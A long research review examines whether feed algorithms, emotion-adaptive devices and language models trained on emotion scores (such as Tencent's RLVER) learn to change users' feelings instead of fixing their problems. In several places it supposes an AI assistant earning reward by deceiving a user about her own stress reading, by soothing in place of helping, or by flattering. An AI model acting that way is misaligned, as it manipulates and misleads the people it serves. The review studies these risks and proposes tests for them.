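Facebook once built a measure of users' emotions into its news feed's objective. Merrill and Oremus (2021) describe this in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post report based on internal company documents. The feed uses thousands of signals to score each post for each user, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. From 2017, each of five emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") counted as much as five likes, so 20 angry reactions added as much to a post's score as 100 likes.

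Facebook was worried that people were posting and talking to each other less. Its engineers reasoned that picking an emoji probably showed a stronger emotional response than tapping "like". One employee warned that favouring controversial posts might bring in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

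An angry reaction was also ambiguous. A user might be angry about the event in a news story but glad to have read about it, or might dislike the post itself. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, although the feed would then show them more posts like it.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the Post's emphasis on anger, since Facebook gave all five reactions the same weight. The figures in the Post's report partly support this. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five likes each, the angry reactions would have counted as about 2 billion likes and the love reactions as 55 billion. Facebook was rewarding strong feeling in general. Angry reactions were a small part of the total, but they were concentrated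 on the posts that caused the most trouble.

The company cut the weight of all five reactions to that of four likes in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In April 2019 it also introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, though the leaked documents don't show what effect this had. Gizmodo's directory of the documents lists a launch note on using predicted anger to reduce the influence of angry reactions. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion, so a demotion that halved such a score still left the post at the top of the feed.

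In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to the weight of two likes each. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. The report doesn't give the sizes of these effects. Facebook also changed other signals in the same revision, such as no longer counting single-character comments, so the change to "angry" may not explain all of these effects. Still, if angry reactions had been keeping people on the site, one would expect activity to fall when those reactions stopped raising a post's rank.

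None of this shows whether users became less angry, because fewer angry posts would lead to fewer angry clicks even if users' tempers hadn't changed.

### Effects on feelings

People cite studies of real feeds to support three claims that need different evidence: that feeds affect how users feel, that they change lasting opinions, and that a system learned to cause such changes because they increased its reward.

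In 2012 Facebook made some users' feeds more positive or more negative and checked whether those users' own posts changed to match. Carroll and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that a feed can affect mood, though the wording of a post is an indirect measure of how its writer feels.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and were asked about their feelings. Comparing the two sets let the researchers separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow.

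The tweets the algorithm picked were angrier than the chronological tweets by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings of the chronological tweets varied). They also made readers angrier, by 0.27 overall and by 0.37 for political tweets. Readers felt more sadness (0.09), anxiety (0.12) and happiness (0.12) as well.

The researchers were surprised that all four emotions increased. They had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms keep the versions of an algorithm that bring people back. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of response, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. People may respond in these ways to anything that stirs them, pleasant or unpleasant. Facebook's engineers had assumed something similar when they gave five emotions the same weight.

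Participants were slightly more likely to say they wanted to see tweets like those the algorithm picked than those in the chronological set (0.06), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological set (0.18). When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, mainly because tweets from the other political side had dropped out. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level.

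The ratings describe how people felt just after reading a tweet for a survey. Someone who scrolls past most tweets may react less, and the study did not test whether people were still angry an hour later.

### Effects on lasting opinions

Participants in the same study also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other political side after reading the tweets the algorithm had picked. If such reactions accumulated, people who used these feeds for months should become more hostile. Experiments testing this have produced mixed results.

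Several large studies in collaboration with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found that changing users' feeds had no effect on polarisation. According to Stray and colleagues, the researchers switched some users to a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. One of the studies measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the change, according to Milli and colleagues. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with recommendations modelled on YouTube's.

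Other experiments changed the content of the feed more selectively and did find an effect. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter). Software checked each post for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile partisan content, and the extension moved such posts up or down. After about a week, this had changed people's feelings about the other party. Stray and colleagues put the effect at 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

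Stray and colleagues extended the technique to Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 users over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced them with ones likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from credible sources.

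Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, as they felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States in recent decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. The effect is still small, at 0.027 standard deviations on the overall index of polarisation. The researchers could change only what people saw on their computers, but most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that made the same changes everywhere might have a larger effect.

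The experiment found no effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the feeds that challenged stereotypes or added news. A feed can apparently make people both less hostile and less satisfied with it, so a recommender rewarded for satisfaction might learn to avoid the posts that reduce hostility.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on the ranking rule. When the ranking both rewarded engagement and was personalised, audiences became more polarised and consumed more extreme content. But what people consume can change without their opinions changing, because a different ranking shows them different content.

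The strongest evidence of an effect on opinions comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their views on the war in Ukraine also became more conservative, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

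Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, users began to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. This may help explain why the Meta studies found no effect when they moved people to a chronological feed. Those studies also switched an algorithm off after it had had years to affect whom people followed.

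It also complicates the idea of a lasting change. If a user's new opinions depend on the activists who now fill her feed, the algorithm has changed her situation more than her dispositions, and the opinions might fade if she stopped following those accounts. The experiment can't distinguish this from a change in her dispositions. It also detected no effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that such identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

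### Whether a platform learned to change its users

An algorithm can make people angrier or more conservative without having learned that doing so increases its reward. Twitter's algorithm predicted how each user would respond to each tweet. If people reply to tweets that annoy them, such an algorithm will show them annoying tweets, even if tweets never change anyone's opinions. This is enough to explain Milli and colleagues' results.

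Facebook's engineers set the weight on angry reactions by hand, and the documents describe people learning from it. Merrill and Oremus point out that anyone who wanted a large audience would have noticed which posts did well. An article about their report in Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2017 finding that highly political publishers were especially good at provoking anger. In 2019, Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher. Human editors can discover a profitable strategy and supply the posts for it, while the software only ranks what they send.

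Milli and colleagues note that studies found viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were already looking for them. Before these studies, many people believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme videos.

The experiment on X shows that the algorithm changed opinions, but it doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. The algorithm may have learned that these posts got more engagement, or the company may have chosen settings that favoured them. Comparing people with and without the algorithm can't distinguish these explanations. Even if engagement was the reason, the posts may have been popular at the time, and the change in opinions may have been a side effect that didn't increase the system's reward.

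Some evidence suggests that hostile users are not much more profitable than calm ones. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased the time they spent on X by 0.32 minutes. Facebook users remained as active as before when the platform stopped counting angry reactions in ranking posts. But these results are averages, and a recommender that adapts to each person could still gain by provoking the few who spend more time on the platform as a result.

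Some platforms use systems that could learn such a strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) mention that Facebook had begun to build reinforcement learning into its recommendations, and Carroll and colleagues cite similar work at YouTube. Even a system trained only on the next click might pick up the strategy from the way companies choose between versions. Companies commonly give two versions to separate groups of users and keep the one that brings more people back, so a version that has made its own group easier to please will do well. This selection process resembles the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, but a company compares far fewer versions, so the effect is probably much weaker.

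A company could test whether a recommender learns to change its users by training one recommender on the next click and another on engagement over several months, then assigning users to them at random. If opinions changed more in the second group, the company could show both groups the same posts and see whether the users whose opinions had changed clicked more. Finding both effects would be good evidence that the recommender had learned to change people because doing so increased engagement. Outside researchers can't run this test with a browser extension, which can rearrange the posts a platform sends but can't retrain the system that chose them.

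## What emotion-adaptive interfaces have done to the people they measure

Experiments on platforms involve thousands of people but seldom show what the ranking software has learned. Studies of emotion-adaptive interfaces are much smaller, but the researchers build the whole system themselves, so they know what it measures and how it can respond. Since the 1990s they have tested computers that apologise, music players that respond to sweating, and robots that watch children's faces.

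To judge whether a study of an emotion-adaptive interface is evidence about whether the system favors changing the user over changing the situation, we need to know what the system measured, what it could act on, whether its rule was fixed or learned, whether the cause of the feeling changed, and what happened to outcomes other than the measurement.

### A computer that apologises

*This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999) tested whether a computer could calm people it had annoyed. Seventy people tried out a new web-based game for five minutes, with a chance of winning $100. For half of them, the game's character kept freezing, as if the network were slow, while the clock ran on.

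The computer then gave each player one of three questionnaires. The first did not ask about feelings and gave players no way to mention the delays. The second let players report the problem and say how they felt. The third added prewritten replies. If a player reported a lot of frustration, the computer displayed text saying that it sounded as though they had felt really frustrated, asking whether that was right, and offering sympathy and an apology for the computer's part in the bad experience. The computer had no sensor and relied on the player's own rating of their frustration.

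Everyone then played again, this time without delays. They had to play for three minutes and could continue for up to 20, although the game was dull and no longer counted towards a prize. Among players who had delays the first time, those who got sympathy played for 967 seconds on average. Those whose feelings the computer had ignored averaged 698 seconds, and those who had only vented averaged 540. Five of the twelve players in the sympathy group were still playing when the time ran out.

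Klein and colleagues infer from how long people played that the messages relieved frustration. But the players' own ratings of frustration and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups. If the messages had calmed people, those people should also have scored more points per minute, and they didn't. With about 12 people in each group, an experiment is likely to detect only very large differences, so the sympathy may have helped in ways that the ratings didn't capture. However, it also lengthened play among people who had experienced no delays. They may have found the game frustrating anyway, or they may just have been returning a courtesy.

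The agent could do nothing about the network. The researchers removed the delays from the second game for everyone, so the experiment doesn't show how long an apology would satisfy people whose problem continued. In the abstract of a longer paper, Klein and colleagues say that people stayed longer with the system that had frustrated them, and they mention possible misuse. A company with unreliable software could use apologies to keep customers who would otherwise complain or ask for their money back. If it trained the software to maximise time spent, this experiment suggests that an apology could add about four and a half minutes per user.

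Oatley (2004), in *The bug in the salad*, thought that the next step after acknowledging frustration was for systems to work with users on repairing its causes. Gaspar-Figueiredo (2023), in *Learning from Interaction*, proposes an interface that would do something of this kind. It has eight possible actions: switching the layout between grid and list in either direction, switching between dark and light colours in either direction, choosing one of three font sizes, and leaving everything alone. Reinforcement learning decides among them, with the reward

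R = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄

where each c is a criterion and each w is its weight. The criteria are how well the interface matches the user's preferences, how quickly they finish a task, how often they succeed, and what emotions a webcam detects.

Every action except doing nothing changes the screen the user is reacting to. The software therefore has few ways to raise its reward except by improving the situation. It could still go wrong if the weight on emotion were high. If people smile at any change, for example, it might learn to keep switching the colours. The two weights on task performance would discourage this if the switching slowed people down. Gaspar-Figueiredo's paper is a research plan and has no results from users.

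### Music chosen by the listener's body

A music player has much less to do with the causes of a mood. In *Tune in to your emotions*, Janssen, van den Broek and Westerink (2011) describe a player they built that learns how a listener's body reacts to songs from their own collection, then selects songs to move them towards a chosen emotional state. They tested it in everyday conditions over several weeks and report that it worked despite noisy measurements and large differences between people.

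The player's model uses kernel density estimation, which turns past observations into a smooth curve showing how likely each size of change is. The curve contains more information than an average. Suppose that two songs each lower a reading by 2 points on average. One does so nearly every time, while the other lowers it by 8 points half the time and raises it by 4 the rest. A player using only the averages would rate the songs equally, but one using the full curves could pick the more dependable song.

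Van der Zwaag (2012) also worked on an affective music player for a doctoral thesis on music and mood. According to the University of Groningen (2012), the player starts with values for how positive and energetic each song is, either estimated from features such as tempo or entered by the listener. It then revises them based on the listener's physiological reactions. If a cheerful song stops working because the listener has heard it too often, the player lowers the song's expected effect.

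An office assistant that learns which responses reduce stress might keep similar records. The important difference is that here the listener picks the target. In the university's example, a man who feels melancholy and wants to stay that way gets a mix of melancholy songs without searching for them. The device has no incentive to make him cheerful. It also doesn't learn why he is melancholy, and it couldn't do anything about the reason if it did.

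Other systems alter the music itself. Chung and Vercoe, in *The Affective Remixer*, use one statistical model to infer the listener's current state and another to rearrange segments of a piece to induce a different state. Williams, Hodge and Wu (2020), in *On the use of AI for Generation of Functional Music*, generate new pieces, partly because people's reactions to familiar music depend on their history with it. They first asked 53 people to compare two calm and two anxious excerpts. A program learned from these comparisons to score new pieces for calmness, and the researchers then measured listeners' skin conductance, which rises with sweating.

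Their system keeps the pieces that affect the listener's emotional level and discards the rest. It therefore selects music for its power to change the person, whatever caused their mood. This makes sense for music therapy, the researchers' intended use. They also suggest using the technique in video games, where the aim might be to frighten the player.

Skin conductance rose during every excerpt, including the calm ones, and was higher for pieces that listeners described as negative. Familiar film music raised it more than unfamiliar music did, even though listeners reported fewer negative feelings about the film music. A music player rewarded only for reducing skin conductance would therefore tend to drop familiar tunes that people felt better about, and it might earn the most reward by playing nothing.

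### A false heartbeat

Music can calm people who know what it is for, but *EmotionCheck* (Costa et al., 2016) tested a method that depends on the user being mistaken about their own heart rate. People partly judge how they feel from their bodies, so noticing a racing heart may make them more anxious. The researchers built a wrist-worn device that vibrates like a slow pulse. In an experiment with 67 people, the false slow heartbeat kept anxiety lower than in the control group and the other conditions.

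The device's designers had decided in advance that a slow beat would calm people. It had no learned policy, and it did not make anything in the user's situation less stressful. It does illustrate a way to lower a stress score that the office example did not include. An assistant that displays the user's score to her could show 30 when the sensor reads 70. If she believes the number and relaxes, the next sensor reading falls, and an assistant that learned from those readings would be rewarded for misinforming her.

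Unlike loosening the strap, this does make her feel calmer. Designers could prevent it by keeping the display out of the assistant's control, but an assistant that can talk could just as easily tell her that she seems calm today.

### Robot tutors rewarded for children's reactions

Two studies of robot tutors come closer to the question, because the robots learned their policies by interacting with children over months. In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon and colleagues, 2016), 34 children played a language game on a tablet with a robot that was placed in their preschool classrooms for two months. Software estimated from each child's face how engaged the child was and how pleasant or unpleasant the child seemed to find the game. Reinforcement learning used these two estimates as its reward and adjusted the robot's words and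 gestures of encouragement to each child.

The children's measured valence rose with the personalising robot, compared with one that did not adapt. The children also learned new words over the sessions, but the researchers report an advantage for personalisation in valence, not vocabulary. This is roughly what one would expect from the robot's design, because its reward came from the children's faces and the policy it learned controlled how it encouraged them, not which words it taught.

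Park and colleagues (2019) ran a three-month study in which a robot and a child took turns telling each other stories. The 67 children were aged four to six and were bilingual or learning English. In one group, the robot learned which stories to tell each child based on the child's engagement and progress in the language. These children learned and retained more of the target words than children whose robot followed a fixed curriculum and children who had no robot. They were also more engaged than the children with the fixed curriculum.

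In this case the children's measured state and their learning improved together. One plausible reason is that the robot could change the lesson and its training took account of language progress as well as engagement. But the two studies also differ in the children's ages, the task and the length of the trial, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

Being able to change the lesson doesn't guarantee a good result either. A tutor rewarded only for happy faces could give a child words she already knows. She would learn less, even though the tutor had changed only her situation and not her attitudes. Anyone who checked only whether the tutor had manipulated the child might rate it above Gordon and colleagues' robot.

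### Meditation until the heart slows

*EarStreAM* (Hummel, Bertog and colleagues, 2026) describes an earpiece for office workers that follows a fixed rule and has no reward. It measures heart rate in the ear canal, along with heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, which tends to fall under stress. When heart rate stays more than 10 percent above the wearer's baseline for a while and variability stays more than 10 percent below, a language model writes a guided meditation and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. The wearer can choose the voice, theme and style. The device doesn't start a meditation if its motion sensors show that the wearer has recently been moving about.

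After each segment of about 280 words, the device checks the heart rate again and stops once the rate is at or below the baseline. Unlike a system rewarded for every further drop, it has no incentive to push the wearer's heart rate below the baseline. It also doesn't learn, so it can't find new ways to lower the heart rate.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. The device first estimates it from age, gender and fitness, then adjusts it during the first five minutes of monitoring, giving the measurements a weight of 70 percent and the estimate 30. Suppose the estimate is 70 beats a minute, but the wearer starts using the device on a tense morning when her heart is beating 84 times a minute. Her baseline becomes about 80. The heart rate condition is then met only above 88, and the meditation ends when her heart rate falls to 80, though she may still be quite tense.

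A lower heart rate would not prove that the meditation had worked either, because heart rates usually come down some time after a stressful event, whatever the person does. A device that keeps talking until this happens will appear to succeed nearly every time, so its makers would need to compare it with silence or an ordinary recording. The paper reports no results from users. It describes a demonstration for conference visitors, some of whom can put a hand in cold water and do mental arithmetic to raise their stress.

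The earpiece also has no access to the cause of the stress, and the meditation takes up time the wearer might have spent dealing with it.

### Learning when to stimulate the brain

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) acts on a person more directly than a voice does. A coil held against the head sends short magnetic pulses into the brain. When the coil is over the area that controls the hand, each pulse makes a hand muscle twitch, and electrodes on the skin measure the size of the response. That size depends partly on when the pulse arrives, because a rhythm in that part of the brain makes the nerve cells more excitable at some moments than at others.

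Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, had an algorithm learn the best moment for each of 25 healthy people. It divided each cycle of the rhythm into eight parts, chose one part for each stimulation, and observed the muscle's response, over 400 trials. In some sessions the reward was

current average response − 1.5 × average response before training

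and in others it was

0.7 × average response before training − current average response

The factors 1.5 and 0.7 don't work as targets, although the researchers describe them as goals. The response before training is a fixed number, and subtracting a fixed number from the reward doesn't change which choice earns the most. Under the first formula, the algorithm's reward keeps rising as the response grows, even past 1.5 times its original size.

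After training with the first formula, stimulation at the learned moment produced larger responses than before training, but stimulation at random moments did not. After training with the second formula, responses were smaller than after training with the first, but not significantly smaller than before training. When people repeated the same kind of session, the algorithm never learned the same moment twice, so it may often have missed the best moment, or the best moment may change from day to day.

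Half an hour later, responses were larger after both kinds of training, including the kind that had rewarded smaller responses. Humaidan and colleagues think the 400 stimulations had strengthened the pathway regardless of their timing. The two stimulated brain areas were also more closely synchronised after the first kind of training than before it, but the researchers found no significant change after the second kind.

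The reward covered only the responses during training, so the algorithm was not rewarded for these later changes. They are side effects that Carroll and colleagues count as influence, and one went in the opposite direction from the reward. The researchers hoped for lasting effects because they want to treat brain disorders, but they did not test whether anyone moved or behaved differently afterwards. The experiment also did not involve mood, and the algorithm could choose only when to stimulate, with no situation to improve.

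Such learning systems are still uncommon. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep Modulation*, cite a review of 148 studies that used stimulation to improve sleep, only 20 of which used a closed loop. In their view, a closed loop must keep adjusting its strategy to the sleeper's response, so a device that waits for a certain stage of sleep and then plays a preset sound would not count. They propose using reinforcement learning to make these adjustments. They also want designers to use only readings that correspond to an ability or behaviour that stimulation can improve. For older people with memory problems, for example, the aim would be to increase slow-wave sleep because it supports memory. This rule would also be useful for emotional readings, though someone would have to measure the ability separately.

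### When the user steers the machine

In all these systems, the machine acts and the person's body responds. *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation* (Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that instead lets the user control the music. Its software converts EEG into a score between 0 (sad) and 1 (happy), updated twice a second, and composes music to match, with a faster tempo and higher notes as the score rises. The rule connecting the score to the music is fixed, and the software is not programmed to produce any particular mood.

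In the main experiment, the researchers asked the five participants, all men, to make the music happier or sadder but didn't tell them how. All five recalled emotional memories or imagined events they were looking forward to, and one also found that a meditative state made the music sadder. Three succeeded to a statistically significant degree in at least one of the two tasks. The researchers ran several tests and used a lenient threshold, allowing a 10 percent chance of a false positive in each.

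It was therefore the participants who had the incentive to change the reading, and they knew what they were trying to do and could stop. But they may not have changed their feelings. In his first session, the man who did best controlled the music fairly well even though his decoder classified only 47 percent of the calibration data correctly, when guessing would get about half right. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that he had adapted to the decoder's faults. If so, he had learned to produce whatever brain activity the software labelled as happy or sad, which may have had little to do with happiness or sadness.

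The music was also an imperfect signal. In a separate test with 11 listeners, reported feelings matched the intended arousal fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.74. For valence, the median correlation was 0.52, and the match was statistically significant for only five listeners. Someone using the interface to cheer up might raise the score without becoming happier, and then hear music that didn't make them happier either.

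### Why the studies leave the main question open

| Study | What the system read | What it could change | Rule | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | Players' frustration ratings | Its messages | Fixed | Longer play, no clear change in reported feelings |
| Janssen and colleagues | Bodily reactions to songs | The choice of song | Learned | The listener's mood was the goal |
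| Williams and colleagues | Skin conductance | The music | Partly learned | Reported feelings sometimes disagreed with the reading |
| Costa and colleagues | Nothing it needed in order to act | A false heartbeat | Fixed | Lower anxiety |
| Gordon and colleagues | Children's faces | Its encouragement | Learned | Words learned, but no reported advantage over the other robot |
| Park and colleagues | Engagement and language progress | The stories | Learned | More words learned and retained |
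| Hummel and colleagues | Heart rate and its variability | A meditation | Fixed | No user results |
| Humaidan and colleagues | Muscle responses | The timing of stimulation | Learned | Altered brain connectivity, behaviour untested |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | EEG | The music, under the user's control | Fixed | Strategies reported by five users |

Together, the studies leave little doubt that a machine can change the readings taken from a person, and sometimes the person's feelings too. The methods are often simple. Klein and colleagues used a few sentences of text, and Costa and colleagues used a vibrating wristband. An assistant built on a language model could use both methods with existing technology.

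These studies are much weaker evidence of what a system would choose. A music player that plays a song to someone worried about money shows no preference for soothing him over paying his bills, because it can only play songs. To find a preference, researchers would have to let a system both soothe the user and fix the problem, and let it learn which to do. They could adapt Klein and colleagues' game so that the software either apologises for the delays or takes half a minute to repair the connection, with the player's frustration rating five minutes later as its reward. The researchers would then vary how long the repair takes and the wait before the rating, and see when the software switched from repairing to apologising.

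The successes also need some discounting. Researchers built most of these systems to change how people feel, so a change in feeling is the intended result, not evidence that a system is out of control. Researchers are also more likely to publish a device that works than one that doesn't. Most of the samples are small, and several experiments lasted less than an hour, which is long enough to alter a mood but too short to show that someone has come to care less about their work. The tutoring studies ran for months, but they measured engagement and language, not whether the children's attitudes to learning had changed in ways that made the children easier to please.

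## Language models trained on users' feelings and approval

A language model can comfort a user and also tell her how to deal with her problem, whereas a music player can only play songs. A language model trained on her feelings therefore comes closer to having a choice between changing her and changing her situation. Researchers have trained models on simulated users' feelings, and at least one company has added real users' approval clicks to the reward of a widely used chatbot.

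### A simulated user with an emotion score

In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent rewarded a language model according to its user's emotion score. The user was another language model, DeepSeek-V3, playing a character with a personality, a troubling backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention.

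After each reply, the simulator works through a fixed list of questions about what the reply was trying to express, whether it suits the hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it. It then moves the emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction, and writes the character's next message to match. At 100 the character says goodbye and leaves satisfied. At 0 the conversation has failed. Otherwise it stops after a set number of exchanges, which the paper gives as eight in one place and ten in another. The reward for the whole conversation is

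r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the score after the last reply.

Wang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for training and another 100 for testing, with eight hidden intentions.

| What the simulated user secretly wants | Training scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agreement that they were not at fault | 66 |
| Guidance in reflecting on their own part | 66 |
| A critical analysis of what went wrong | 66 |
| Deep empathy instead of simple comfort | 64 |
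| Someone to listen while they vent | 63 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that helps them out of their difficulties | 58 |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 |

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Training raised the average final score from 13.3 to 79.2 in the best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply. The share of conversations that ended at 100 rose from 2 to 42 percent, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 on the same test.

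Wang and colleagues call the score verifiable because the simulator derives it through explicit steps that anyone can inspect. Inspecting those steps shows how the simulator reached a score, but not whether a person would have felt the same. The simulator's scores correlate with an established questionnaire about relationships. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have adapted to what DeepSeek-V3 rates highly.

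### From solutions to empathy

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 sort the replies into five strategies: praise, deep empathy, help with venting, advice, and problem analysis. In the best version, deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53. The paper describes these figures as a proportion of turns, but they are probably uses per conversation. Praise also became much more common. Advice stayed below 1.1 in every training run, and problem analysis also remained rare.

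They also calculated the average change in the emotion score after the model used each strategy. Early in training, nearly every strategy lowered the score, and advice lowered it by about 4 points. Eight such replies would lower it by about 30 points out of 100, which gave the model a strong incentive to do something else. By the end, advice from the best version of the model raised the score on average. The model had apparently learned when to give advice and how to phrase it, though it had not learned to give more of it.

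A separate analysis placed each version of the model on two scales from −5 to +5, one from solution-oriented to empathy-oriented and the other from structured to creative. A language model assigned the positions using summaries of why conversations had gone well or badly and counts of the strategies used. The original model started near (−4.50, −3.33). The paper doesn't specify which number belongs to which scale, but either way the model was strongly solution-oriented and structured. After training, the best version reached +4.08 on the empathy scale, and a version trained with a different algorithm reached +3.92. The best version's style also crossed the midpoint, from −1.17 to +0.83, as it replaced bullet points with more narrative coaching.

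### Real empathy, or a neglected problem

Wang and colleagues believe the model replaced shallow advice with real empathy. They describe advice and problem analysis as low-effort shortcuts. This view has some merit, since a model can produce a list of tips that takes little account of what the person said. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025), a study of empathy in chatbots, reports user complaints that chatbots put solutions ahead of validating people's emotions. Only 58 of the 500 simulated users wanted advice on their difficulties. When a language model graded the replies on several abilities, the trained models did better than the original on all of them, including the quality of their solutions.

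A critic could say that the same model had learned to change users' feelings without addressing their problems. Half of the simulated users wanted advice, analysis or help in reflecting on themselves, yet advice and problem analysis stayed rare. The grades for solutions are weak evidence against this criticism, because suggestions such as making a cup of tea or listening to a favourite song count as good "action support" for some users on the grading scale. Such suggestions might change how someone feels in the moment without addressing the cause.

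The simulator's instructions define the emotion score by how much the character enjoys the conversation and engages with it, so the score doesn't measure how the character feels about the problem either. Someone can enjoy a conversation about a bullying manager and still dread going to work as much as before.

One of the paper's experiments gives the critic some support. The usual simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when a reply misses what the character wants, so Wang and colleagues also built a stricter one that requires the model to address the character's goal. The best model scored 59.6 with the stricter simulator, compared with 79.2 with the usual one. The stricter simulator also reveals less about its character, which makes the task harder, so empty encouragement doesn't explain the whole 20-point gap. Training on the stricter simulator didn't help. The resulting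 model scored only 44.7 with that simulator, and its solutions got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that most of its conversations never reached the point where advice would have been appropriate.

The simulation can't settle the dispute, because the character's circumstances never change. A chat partner can change a user's circumstances only by giving advice that the user later follows, and the simulation ends before the character could follow any. Suppose the model tells a character who is about to lose his job how to appeal, and the appeal would succeed a week later. His relief would come too late to count toward the model's reward. Advice can raise the reward only if the character feels better on hearing it. The office assistant was in a similar position when it looked only a few hours ahead, and soothing brought it the most reward.

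The prompt also gave the model the goal of improving its friend's mood or bringing the two of them closer, and empathy is a reasonable way to pursue that goal. The prompt presumably stayed the same throughout training, so it can't explain the shift by itself, but a model with a neutral prompt might not have shifted as far. The instructions for writing the backstories also favored empathy, since they put the character's hidden intention ahead of seeking specific advice.

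The experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can learn to raise an emotion score through conversation, but poor evidence that it prefers soothing people to helping them. To test for that preference, researchers could let the simulated user leave, act on what the model said, and return a week later with a new score. If the model still avoided giving advice when good advice increased its reward, the critic would have a much stronger case.

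### Newer emotion rewards

Researchers have since developed more elaborate rewards, mostly to recognise empathy better. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) judges a reply from both the supporter's and the user's perspectives, and adds a bystander that monitors the whole conversation. In a blinded study, 70 percent of preferences were for the PERM model. The bystander might penalise a reply that pleases the user but is bad for her, though only if its instructions cover that.

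*From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) follows *PERM* in combining several scores with a harmonic mean, so a model can't make up for ignoring one aspect of empathy by excelling at another. If a reply scores 0.9 on one dimension and 0.1 on another, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. The combined score still leaves out any quality that no dimension measures, such as whether the user's problem gets solved.

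Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fixed rewards work poorly for conversations because people's needs change as they talk. Their system writes new grading criteria at each turn, covering cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, so someone who first wants to be heard and then wants a plan could get both. *EmoLLM* (2026) rewards a model for linking the facts of the situation to the user's likely state and emotion, and to a strategy for the reply. This should make it harder to earn reward with comfort that ignores the facts, but the model can still earn reward when the user's situation doesn't improve.

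Some of these rewards also adapt to the individual user. *Echo-N1* (2025) uses a user's recent exchanges with the model to infer what kind of empathy she prefers, on the grounds that people often can't describe their own needs accurately. That is probably true, and inferring preferences should help a model avoid giving everyone the same sympathy. But if a user responds well to flattery, a reward that adapts to her will reinforce it.

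### Training on simulated approval

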